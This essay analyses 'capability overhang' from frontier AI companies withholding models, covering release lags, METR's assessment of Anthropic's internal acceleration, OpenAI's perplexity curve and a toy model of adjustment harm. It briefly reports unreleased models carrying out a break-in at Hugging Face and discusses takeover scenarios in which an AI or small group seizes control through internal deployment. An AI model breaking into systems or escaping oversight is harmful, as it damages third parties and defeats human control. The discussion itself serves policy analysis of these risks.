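# Capability overhang from withholding frontier AI models

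## What the argument says and where it comes from

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, use them internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Capability overhang from withholding is the gap that grows in the meantime between what existing models can do and what the rest of society has adjusted to. The worry is that a later release, a leak or a rival catching up will then come as a shock.

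By the end of 2026 this had become a practical matter. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report dated 24 November for the news site Axios, describes unreleased models at the two companies that are "far more powerful" than anything they have on the market. According to the report, many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some would rather stop training new ones. The report's sources are more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates. Some of the models' abilities are visible from outside the companies. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging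 Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. In these replies, neither company disputed that the stronger models exist, but "far more powerful" is an insider's description without a measurement, so it is unclear how much stronger they are.

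A middle course is also under discussion. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a summary of the same reporting, the companies could offer access through particular applications in business, science and mathematics while keeping the full capabilities to themselves.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Public release means that anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, or that anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Restricted access means that the only outsiders who may use the model are chosen ones, such as security firms, researchers or governments. The release lag is the time from a model's first internal use to its public release. The hidden gap is the difference in capability between the best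 unreleased model and the best model the public can use from any developer, so a company that withholds a model no better than what its rival already sells has not created a hidden gap.

### The argument step by step

1. While a company withholds its best model, capability inside the company keeps rising.
2. Society absorbs little of a capability that it cannot see or use.
3. The capability gets out anyway, through a later release, a leak, a theft or a rival that catches up.
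4. One large late step does more harm than several small early ones.
5. So companies should release early and often.

Absorption covers every adjustment that makes a capability less disruptive: patched software, changed rules, new skills, new defences.

The last line is the conclusion, and it fails if any of the other lines does. If the withheld capability never got out, it could not arrive as a shock, however large it had grown. If harm simply added up, so that ten small steps did as much damage as one big one, withholding would postpone the damage without adding to it, which most people would count in its favour. If governments and software makers could prepare well enough from a written description, a company could publish the description and withhold the model. The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that the early releases do not themselves cause more harm than the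 late step they prevent.

The claim that capability keeps rising behind closed doors rests on the automation of AI research. Stix and colleagues, writing for the evaluation group Apollo Research, point out that a company can use a strong model to automate the work of its own AI researchers, its scarcest and most valuable labour, which lets the leading company extend its lead. This gives the company a reason to gradually reduce external releases, and they expect a growing number of systems to be used only internally, possibly for their whole working life.

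In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2 December 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that if progress speeds up, the same release lag hides more capability. A three-month delay hides twice as much once research runs twice as fast. Patel suspects that the lag itself will lengthen too. A public release requires classifiers to catch misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal work, and extra training for skills the company's own researchers don't need, such as slide design. This slows down work on the next model. Releases that visibly threaten jobs may also provoke governments, whereas quiet internal use may not. Patel's argument gives reasons, based on incentives, why the gap should widen, but doesn't establish whether it has.

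### Three meanings of "overhang"

In debates about pausing AI, "overhang" refers to unused hardware. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) explains the concern with a thought experiment in which a policy bans all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lapses. Chips keep improving during the ban, so developers can afterward train with far more computing power than before, and capability rises sharply, perhaps in a single jump. The post finds no examples of overhang in other technologies. Even for AI, the effect is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models. In one, a developer that resumes training catches up to the curve it would have followed without the pause. In the other, it continues at the old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. The post places the truth somewhere between the two.

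Some people who worry about AI distrust the hardware argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave it in 2023 as a reason to move fast, then rushed to build much more hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this as a case study in how executives adopt whatever argument might excuse racing. The same objection comes up with withheld models.

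OpenAI gave "overhang" a new meaning in January 2026. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* defines the term as the gap between what AI tools can do and what ordinary users do with them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) instead compares what the systems can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. "Adoption gap" is a clearer name for both. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that "frontier users" draw on seven times as much of the technology's "intelligence" as the average user (Fortune, 2026). Among more than 70 countries where ChatGPT is widely used, some use its advanced features three times as much per person as others. Osborne (2026), who heads OpenAI's programme for governments, warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that a few countries could pull further ahead in ways that are hard to reverse. These figures warrant some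 caution because OpenAI sells the tools it wants people to use more.

The hidden gap is a third kind of overhang. A withheld model already exists and can be released in full on a single day, whereas with unused hardware the stronger models have yet to be trained, and nobody can be sure how long that would take. The failure to find hardware-style overhangs in other technologies is therefore weak evidence about withholding. The policy implications also differ. Unused hardware is an argument against pausing training, while a pause would stop the hidden gap from growing, so neither argument supports the other.

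The adoption gap is harder to fit into the argument about withholding. When a company releases a stronger model, the hidden gap shrinks but the adoption gap grows, because people now have access to capabilities they have not yet learned to use. If this backlog is already large, a further release adds to it, and the benefit claimed for release is delayed until people catch up.

### Knowing about a capability and being able to use it

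"Cannot see or use" combines two conditions, and a company can remove one without removing the other. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a good example of how knowledge alone can help. Image generators without safeguards can produce photorealistic pictures of arbitrary scenes. People who know this are harder to fool because they can distrust a suspicious photograph, even if they have no access to the generator.

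Claude Mythos Preview is an example of the same separation at the frontier. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks, for a model it did not intend to release to the public. The public could read about Mythos, but only a selected group of technology partners could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare for the model's skill at attacking software.

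Some critics of Anthropic's secrecy about its models ask only for more disclosure and outside scrutiny. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says that its demand for openness does not necessarily mean making such models widely available. It calls for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. METR also wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for handling them, though it grants that keeping a model's existence secret provides some security.

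People can make some adjustments to a new model just by reading about it, but others require using it. A legislator can draft a rule from a system card. A hospital cannot repair its software just by reading that a model is good at finding flaws; someone has to run a model on that software, or on the products the hospital bought. Office workers also need to use a new tool to learn it. The case for public release is therefore strongest where many different people need hands-on use, and weakest where awareness is enough.

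### From 2023 to 2026

The best-known early version is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems generally smarter than humans. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. It also argues that, because expert predictions about AI have mostly been wrong, a company should learn by deploying weaker systems and watching what happens, which can avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Later critics and admirers both tend to leave out OpenAI's condition that the balance of upsides and downsides could shift at some point, in which case the company would significantly change its plans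 for continuous deployment.

In a reply that year on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander objected that if gradual release is supposed to let society adapt, a company should release one model, wait until society has adapted and safety researchers have learned what they can, and only then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of these. In his view, OpenAI was gradualist only in the sense that it was not doing lots of research in secret and releasing it all at once. If Mills's sources are right, even that had become doubtful by late 2026.

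In between, OpenAI had moved further towards release. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company came to describe its temporary withholding of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, as "outsized caution" that came from picturing AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, disagreed, arguing that GPT-2's staged release was already an example of the gradual approach.

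The fullest recent statement of the argument comes from outside the companies. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes, dates from about the end of June 2026, by its own count four months after Anthropic first deployed Mythos internally on 24 February. It is written in a personal capacity and calls its recommendation tentative. The post first warns that an AI, or a small group of people who control one, could take over. A model used inside the company helps to build its successor and so shapes the successor's goals, which means that safety tests just before public release may come too late. This part of the case concerns internal deployment itself and would hold even if the public were only a week behind. The post brings in the hidden gap between internal and public models when it discusses the costs of delay.

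One harm of withholding models is that the public does not know what they can do. The post's example is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly build better ones while only the leading company and a few senior officials watch. The public's models are months behind, which contributes to the lack of an effective response. The writer thinks restricted access would not solve this, because full public use shows what models can do and makes that widely known.

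Delay also concentrates power, because it keeps the strongest models under the control of a few companies. This concern is most serious if the capability never spreads, so a reader who thinks companies can keep their models locked up indefinitely may reject the argument about shocks and still want a small gap between withheld and released models.

Access to the models would also help outsiders. More defenders could guard against misuse, safety researchers would have better systems to study and to automate their work with, and the public would gain tools for reasoning and coordination. The post seriously considers the opposite plan, which is to always keep public models behind the frontier so that defenders have the largest possible lead. It objects that this plan takes discipline, costs a great deal of money, and leaves society less prepared if the public models ever do jump in capability.

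For these reasons the writer would have released Mythos soon after training, and is wary of laws that tie duties to public release, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model. The writer concedes that release has drawbacks, mainly near-term misuse and faster AI research by rivals, and the post's subtitle makes an exception for delays that also slow development and internal deployment. The argument relies on *AI 2027*, which is fiction, and on the writer's own judgement. The post explains how a large gap could do harm but gives no example of one that did.

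A footnote goes further and argues that companies whose models can nearly or fully automate AI research should release them publicly before using them for that research. Patel's essay proposes much the same rule for the whole industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days before the company may use it to build its successor. Companies could still take time to add safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. That last exception weakens the rule, because the public would have no direct experience of the internal model's most consequential ability.

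Patel also responds to the employees who told Axios that their models are too dangerous to release. Patel argues that if a company cannot trust its monitoring to catch a model that helps someone make a bioweapon, it is even less justified in letting that model build the next one. On this view, the problems of safe public use are a subset of the problems of safe internal use. That seems too strong, because strangers can try prompt after prompt on a public model until one works, while the users of an internal model are mostly staff who want it to work safely. A model could be reliable when staff use it and still be unsafe to release to the public.

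## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

A company can use a finished model internally for months before releasing it to the public. How much capability the public misses depends on the length of this delay and how fast the company's newer models improve. The best evidence on both dates from November 2026, when METR published an assessment of progress inside Anthropic, and OpenAI published part of its own internal record. Neither document gives the size of the gap, so readers have to estimate it from the delay and the rate of improvement.

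### Where the months go

A developer first trains a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then uses further techniques, such as rewarding good answers, to bring out particular skills. Staff can start using the model when this second stage ends, or try an early version sooner. The release lag starts when staff can first use the model, but outsiders more often learn when training ended, which only roughly approximates that date.

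Testing comes next and can take a long time. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). A company must also build the safeguards and do the commercial and legal work that Patel lists. Some of this work can overlap with testing, so the total lag can be shorter than the time for each step added together.

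Serving a model to customers uses chips that the company could use for its own research. One of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed guessed that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. A company that believes this has a reason to delay a release even after the safety work is finished. It can also use distillation, training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the large one, and sell only the smaller model. Another participant expected companies to do this, partly because competitors could otherwise distil the large model themselves. Much of the gap between internal and public models would then remain after a release, because the strongest version would stay inside the company.

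Finally, the company may decide to hold the model back. Field and colleagues asked their participants in August and September 2025 whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. In the detailed results, 20 participants gave a clear answer. Half expected such models to stay internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as company culture or government intervention. The second count is safer to cite because it keeps the undecided participants separate.

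The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned scarce computing power, and six mentioned security or the spread of capabilities. Ten pointed to financial pressure to release models. A startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy because the companies must keep raising billions of dollars and showing investors growing revenue. Seven thought governments might step in to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves.

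These predictions come from a small group that was unusually interested in the question. The interviewers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who accepted came through personal contacts and recommendations. The study is useful for understanding why a company might hold a model back, but not for estimating how often companies do so.

### From months to capability

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can do, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose this length doubles every D months, and suppose the best public model is as good as the best internal model was L months ago. There have been L/D doublings since then, so the internal model can do tasks longer by a factor of

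gap = 2^(L/D)

If a company releases its best model unchanged, L at the moment of release equals the release lag. The table shows the gap for three lags at three speeds of progress.

| Lag (L) | D = 7 months | D = 4 months | D = 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2x | 1.4x | 2x |
| 4 months | 1.5x | 2x | 4x |
| 8 months | 2.2x | 4x | 16x |

If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, a four-month release lag puts a company's unreleased models ahead of its public ones by a factor of two. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lag produces a factor of four, even though the company hasn't decided to withhold anything for longer. Patel's point that doubling the speed doubles the hidden progress is true if progress is counted in doublings, but the gap in task length is squared. To keep the gap at a factor of two, the company would have to cut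 its lag to two months, and testing and legal work don't necessarily speed up when research does.

METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's update for 2026, puts the newer trend at about 10x a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about 3x a year before 2024. Six months of testing like GPT-4's would leave public models behind by a factor of about 1.7 at the old rate and 3.2 at the new one. The post predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards good results, made up a sizable share of computing budgets, but METR found the opposite, at least at Anthropic.

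The gap also widens between releases and narrows at each new one. Suppose a company's internal models improve steadily, and it releases a model every four months with a three-month lag. The public model is three months behind on release day and seven months behind just before the next release. With a four-month doubling time, the gap therefore ranges from 1.7x to 3.4x, so any single figure for how far ahead the company is depends on when it is measured.

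The formula shows how an unchanged delay can hide more capability, but it doesn't measure how much harm that capability would do if it got out. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The difference may matter little for most uses and a great deal for others, for example if the longer task is a complete cyberattack and the shorter one is only its first half.

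### Anthropic's unreleased models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives outsiders their closest look yet at a leading company's unreleased models. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its researchers saw benchmark scores for internal models, figures on computing power and training, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive and redacted much of the evidence from the public version.

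METR refers to three of the unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively. METR also lists an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, so keeping models internal is not new at the company, but by late 2026 unreleased models were following one another more quickly.

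METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Thomas illustrates this kind of ratio in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* with a hypothetical example in which the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so the pace has doubled. A company could double its pace and still release every model immediately, leaving no gap between its unreleased and public models.

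The confidence interval also understates the uncertainty, since Thomas notes that the estimate varies even more widely across the different methods METR examined. METR judges overall, from the index and other evidence, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

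The size of the gap depends heavily on where the acceleration falls in this range. If index scores rise linearly with the number of doublings in task length (an assumption made here for the arithmetic), a release lag that used to mean a twofold gap in task length now means a gap of 2^1.9, or about 3.7-fold, at an acceleration of 1.9. The gap is 2.5-fold if the acceleration is 1.3 and 8-fold if it is 3. Even if the release lag were known exactly, the size of the gap would still be uncertain by about a factor of three.

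#### With and without the unreleased models

Anthropic's document for its model Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher, Infobae explains, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is small and well inside the confidence interval, but the unreleased models also change the shape of the trend. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes that argument hard to defend.

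After a one-time jump, the gap returns to its usual size as soon as the company releases the model that made the jump. If the pace of progress has increased, every later model held back for the same number of months will be further ahead of public models than its predecessors were. Distinguishing between these cases requires evidence about unreleased models, which the public normally doesn't have.

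METR attributes most of the acceleration in progress, about 80% on a very uncertain estimate, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers mostly use the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. This is the feedback loop that Stix and colleagues predicted, and it is stronger evidence for the first step of the argument than a benchmark trend alone.

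In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a programmer who works faster may only end up waiting longer for an experiment to finish.

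Another problem is that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and models may improve more on those than on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look fast by comparison. However, METR found no bottleneck that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this finding, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

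The training dates give a rough estimate of the gap. Model 2 finished training in July, and Model 4 followed about two to three months later. If no company had released anything as good as Model 2 by early November, the public was behind by at least the progress between those two models. If task length doubles every two to four months, that progress is a factor of about 1.4 to 2.8. The estimate relies on a general trend because Anthropic has not published scores for these models. The real gap would be larger if the best public model was well below Model 2.

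### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives scores for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward. He was arguing for common limits on AI development and wanted a measure that all companies could use to set them.

The measure is log-perplexity. A model reads a text it was not trained on and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The score depends on the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

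log-perplexity = the average of −log(p) over all tokens in the text

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0 by giving every correct token a probability of 1. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

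| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 44% |
| OpenAI model used on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences with large changes in what the models can do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason productively in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and after staff switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a Slack thread. Nobody had known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This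 weakens any plan to judge a withheld model by its score alone, since even the developer has to use the model to find out what it can do.

OpenAI's plot also includes unreleased work. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi sees in the plot a huge improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The improvement began with GPT-5.3. According to a footnote described in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steeper curve mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. If that is right, the feedback loop that METR uses to explain Anthropic's steeper curve may still be weak at OpenAI. But Pachocki expects automation to matter more soon, and thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

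#### What log-perplexity misses

Pachocki names four limits of the measure, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody cares about predicting the next token for its own sake. The score leaves out progress made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly improves a model's abilities without changing its log-perplexity. Finally, because some of the text is unpredictable, no model can score below a certain level, but nobody knows what that level is.

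Because the floor is unknown, it is especially hard to infer a gap in capability from a difference in scores. If the floor were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. OpenAI expects this kind of effect, with ever smaller improvements in the score corresponding to larger leaps in ability. An internal model with a slightly better score could therefore be much more capable in practice.

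Step-by-step reasoning causes the opposite problem, in which models with similar log-perplexity scores have very different abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same, as thezvi notes. OpenAI made a great deal of progress in between through reasoning and other post-training, but comparing log-perplexity would show almost none of it.

The curve itself is also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and thezvi says the scores might not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so such a change can alter a model's score even if the model predicts the text equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi thinks is unlikely but possible. OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

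#### Murati's claim in 2024

In 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in the company's labs were not far ahead of what the public could use. OpenAI's curve is consistent with her claim. Pretraining barely improved on GPT-4 in that period, except in the larger GPT-4.5, so OpenAI was unlikely to have been withholding a far better base model. But the curve can't confirm her claim, because progress in those years was mostly in reasoning, which log-perplexity doesn't measure.

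Even if Murati was right, her remark describes a time when an ordinary release lag left a much smaller gap between internal and public models. At the pre-2024 pace of 3x a year, a four-month lag amounts to a factor of about 1.4. By November 2026, OpenAI's own plot showed an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2. Her remark is not good evidence about the present because the conditions it relied on no longer hold.

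### Comparing with the best public model from any developer

METR's and OpenAI's figures each describe one company's progress against its own past, but the hidden gap depends on what rivals have released. If company A has kept its best model internal for eight months and capability doubles every four months, A's customers are behind by a factor of four. If company B now sells a model as good as the one A had two months ago, the hidden gap is only 1.4x, and the software makers and regulators who need to adapt can learn from B's model instead. A's secrecy still affects its profits and influence, but has little effect on how prepared everyone else is.

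Competition only helps in this way if some leading company releases its latest models. If Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their future models internal, the best public model would come from the next most advanced developer. The gap would depend on how far that developer lagged behind them, and that lag can't be determined from any one company's release schedule.

Companies' models can be compared directly in only one case. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text, using the same tokenization, and got a score of 0.819. Microsoft describes this as close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 Base was therefore well behind the OpenAI model that scored 0.76, at least in pretraining. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring errors per byte of text instead of per token, which would let companies with different tokens compare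 scores if they also used the same test text.

More evidence is available for public models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a table of capability scores with each model's developer, release date and type of access. The table includes one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician from May 2026, but has no score for it. The public scores are imprecise. GPT-5 nano scores about 141 and GPT-5.4 mini about 149, but their margins of error slightly overlap. Testers are also running out of good tests. The title of a METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that public models' research abilities "are getting harder to measure". An outsider estimating the gap therefore has an imprecise score for the public model and often no score for the unreleased one.

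Outsiders can't work out how capable unreleased models are from what the companies choose to publish. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledges in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders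 and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies.

The first step of the argument is therefore well supported for Anthropic, where METR saw capability rising quickly while the best models remained unreleased. It is fairly well supported for OpenAI, though that evidence comes from the company itself. Nobody outside Google DeepMind or the other developers has comparable data on their models. A hidden gap of a few months' progress is plausible, but a gap of years would require either a much longer delay than the known training dates suggest or a much faster pace than METR found.

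Even if a company released all its models, the public couldn't do as much with them as the company can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A company can have thousands of copies of a model work on a problem for weeks, which a customer with a monthly subscription can't do. Some of the apparent lead of unreleased models may therefore come from this extra computing power.

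## Why one large step can do more harm than several small ones

When a company releases a model it has withheld, the public can receive a few months of unseen progress in one day. Whether this does more harm than releasing the same progress in stages depends on how quickly people adjust to new capabilities, and on how steeply harm rises with the amount of change they haven't yet adjusted to. Both factors vary so much between areas that one large release may do more harm than several small ones in software but not in employment.

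### How fast people can adjust

Fixing software is usually the quickest kind of absorption. Someone finds a flaw, the maker writes and tests a fix, and every organisation that runs the program installs it. A strong model can shorten the first two stages to hours, but installing the fix can take a hospital months because it cannot switch off its machines at short notice. Some old devices no longer get fixes at all. Software makers and users can do much of this work before a model's public release, as the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing set out to do with Mythos.

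Hands-on access to AI models matters most for retraining workers, which takes years. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a working paper on AI and employment, cites research on American labour markets exposed to competition from Chinese imports, where job and wage losses lasted more than a decade and many people left the labour force for good.

Legislation is slow too. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. Narrow rules can follow a visible failure more quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden stock-market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs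 such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Public use of a model can speed up lawmaking by exposing problems, although evidence of those problems matters more to legislators than the public use itself.

Biological defences take even longer to build. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, but producing enough doses for the world took much longer. Disease surveillance, better ventilation and stockpiles of protective equipment take years of public spending. A government can start on all of these in response to a credible warning, without the public having access to a model that might help someone design a pathogen.

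The claim that society adapts little to AI capabilities it cannot see or use therefore holds strongly for workplace skills, partly for software and law, and only weakly for biological defence.

### A simple model of the backlog

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Society absorbs a fixed share *a* of its backlog in each period. The backlog in period *t* is whatever remained from the period before, plus whatever has just arrived:

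B(t) = (1 − a) × B(t − 1) + new capability

Suppose a company has 12 units of capability to release. It can release 3 units in each of four periods, or withhold everything until the fourth period and release all 12 then. Harm in each period is the square of the backlog, so doubling the backlog quadruples the harm.

If society absorbs half of the backlog per period, the small steps produce backlogs of 3, 4.5, 5.25 and about 5.6, after which the backlog halves every period. The squares of these backlogs add up to about 99. The single step produces a backlog of 12, then 6, then 3 and so on, and the squares add up to 192. The table gives the total harm at three speeds of absorption. In the last column, people's preparation while the company withheld the model has halved the large step before the release.

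| Share absorbed per period | Four steps of 3 | One step of 12 | One step of 12, halved by preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 144 | 36 |
| Half | 99 | 192 | 48 |
| One tenth | 668 | 758 | 189 |

Four small steps do a quarter of the harm of one large step if society absorbs everything between releases, but 88% of the harm if it absorbs only a tenth of the backlog each time. In the second case, people have hardly dealt with the first three steps when the fourth arrives, and the backlog reaches 10.3, compared with 12 after one large step. This was essentially Scott Alexander's complaint about OpenAI's releases in 2023.

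Small steps also cause harm sooner. If society absorbs a tenth per period, the small steps do 214 units of harm over the first four periods, while the single large step does 144. The small steps' total becomes the lower one only later, while people are still adjusting to the large step. An official who expects to leave office after four periods therefore has a reason to prefer withholding.

Real progress does not stop at 12 units, so suppose that 3 new units appear every period and that the company releases them either as they appear or every fourth period in steps of 12. If society absorbs half of the backlog each period, the average harm per period settles at 36 for small steps and 54 for large ones. If it absorbs a tenth, the figures are 900 and 912. Halving the pace of progress would cut the 900 to 225, so when absorption is slow, the overall pace affects harm far more than the size of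 each release.

#### The shape of harm

These results depend on the assumption that harm rises with the square of the backlog. If harm is proportional to the backlog, each unit does the same total damage whenever it arrives, so the two schedules do equal harm (24 each at half absorption). If harm rises less than proportionally, small steps are worse. For example, if harm rises with the square root of the backlog and absorption is full, the small steps do 6.9 in total harm and the single large step does 3.5.

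Harm may well rise more than proportionally with the size of a step when many victims depend on the same few helpers. If a security team can make five urgent fixes a week and twenty are needed at once, fifteen flaws stay open after the first week, and attackers can exploit them in the meantime. Other harms level off. One serious flaw may be enough to shut down a hospital, and a second adds little. In the extreme case, a model gives someone the last piece of help they need to start a pandemic, and releasing that model in an early, small step would only bring the pandemic forward. None of the economic work discussed below uses data on AI to estimate how harm grows with step size, so the claim that it grows with the square remains an assumption.

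#### How good preparation has to be

If a society absorbs half per period, preparation that halves the large step reduces its harm to 48, about half the harm from the small steps. Much less preparation could still be worthwhile. With access to each release, the society has absorbed 6.4 of the 12 units by the time the fourth small step arrives. Without access, it needs to prepare for only 3.4 units to break even, because it has avoided the harm that the earlier releases would have done. Across the three rows of the table, the break-even point lies between 44% and 67% of what people would have absorbed with access to the released models.

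In this model, withholding is therefore better if people can do somewhat more than half of their adjusting without public access. That is plausible for biological defence and the most important software, but much less so for office work.

The model leaves out the benefits of using a capability early, and it treats all units alike. It also leaves out the effect of practice: a hospital that has learned to install urgent fixes within a week for one AI model will probably be quicker with the next. If the absorbed share rises in this way, small steps do better than the table shows.

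### Sudden and gradual reform

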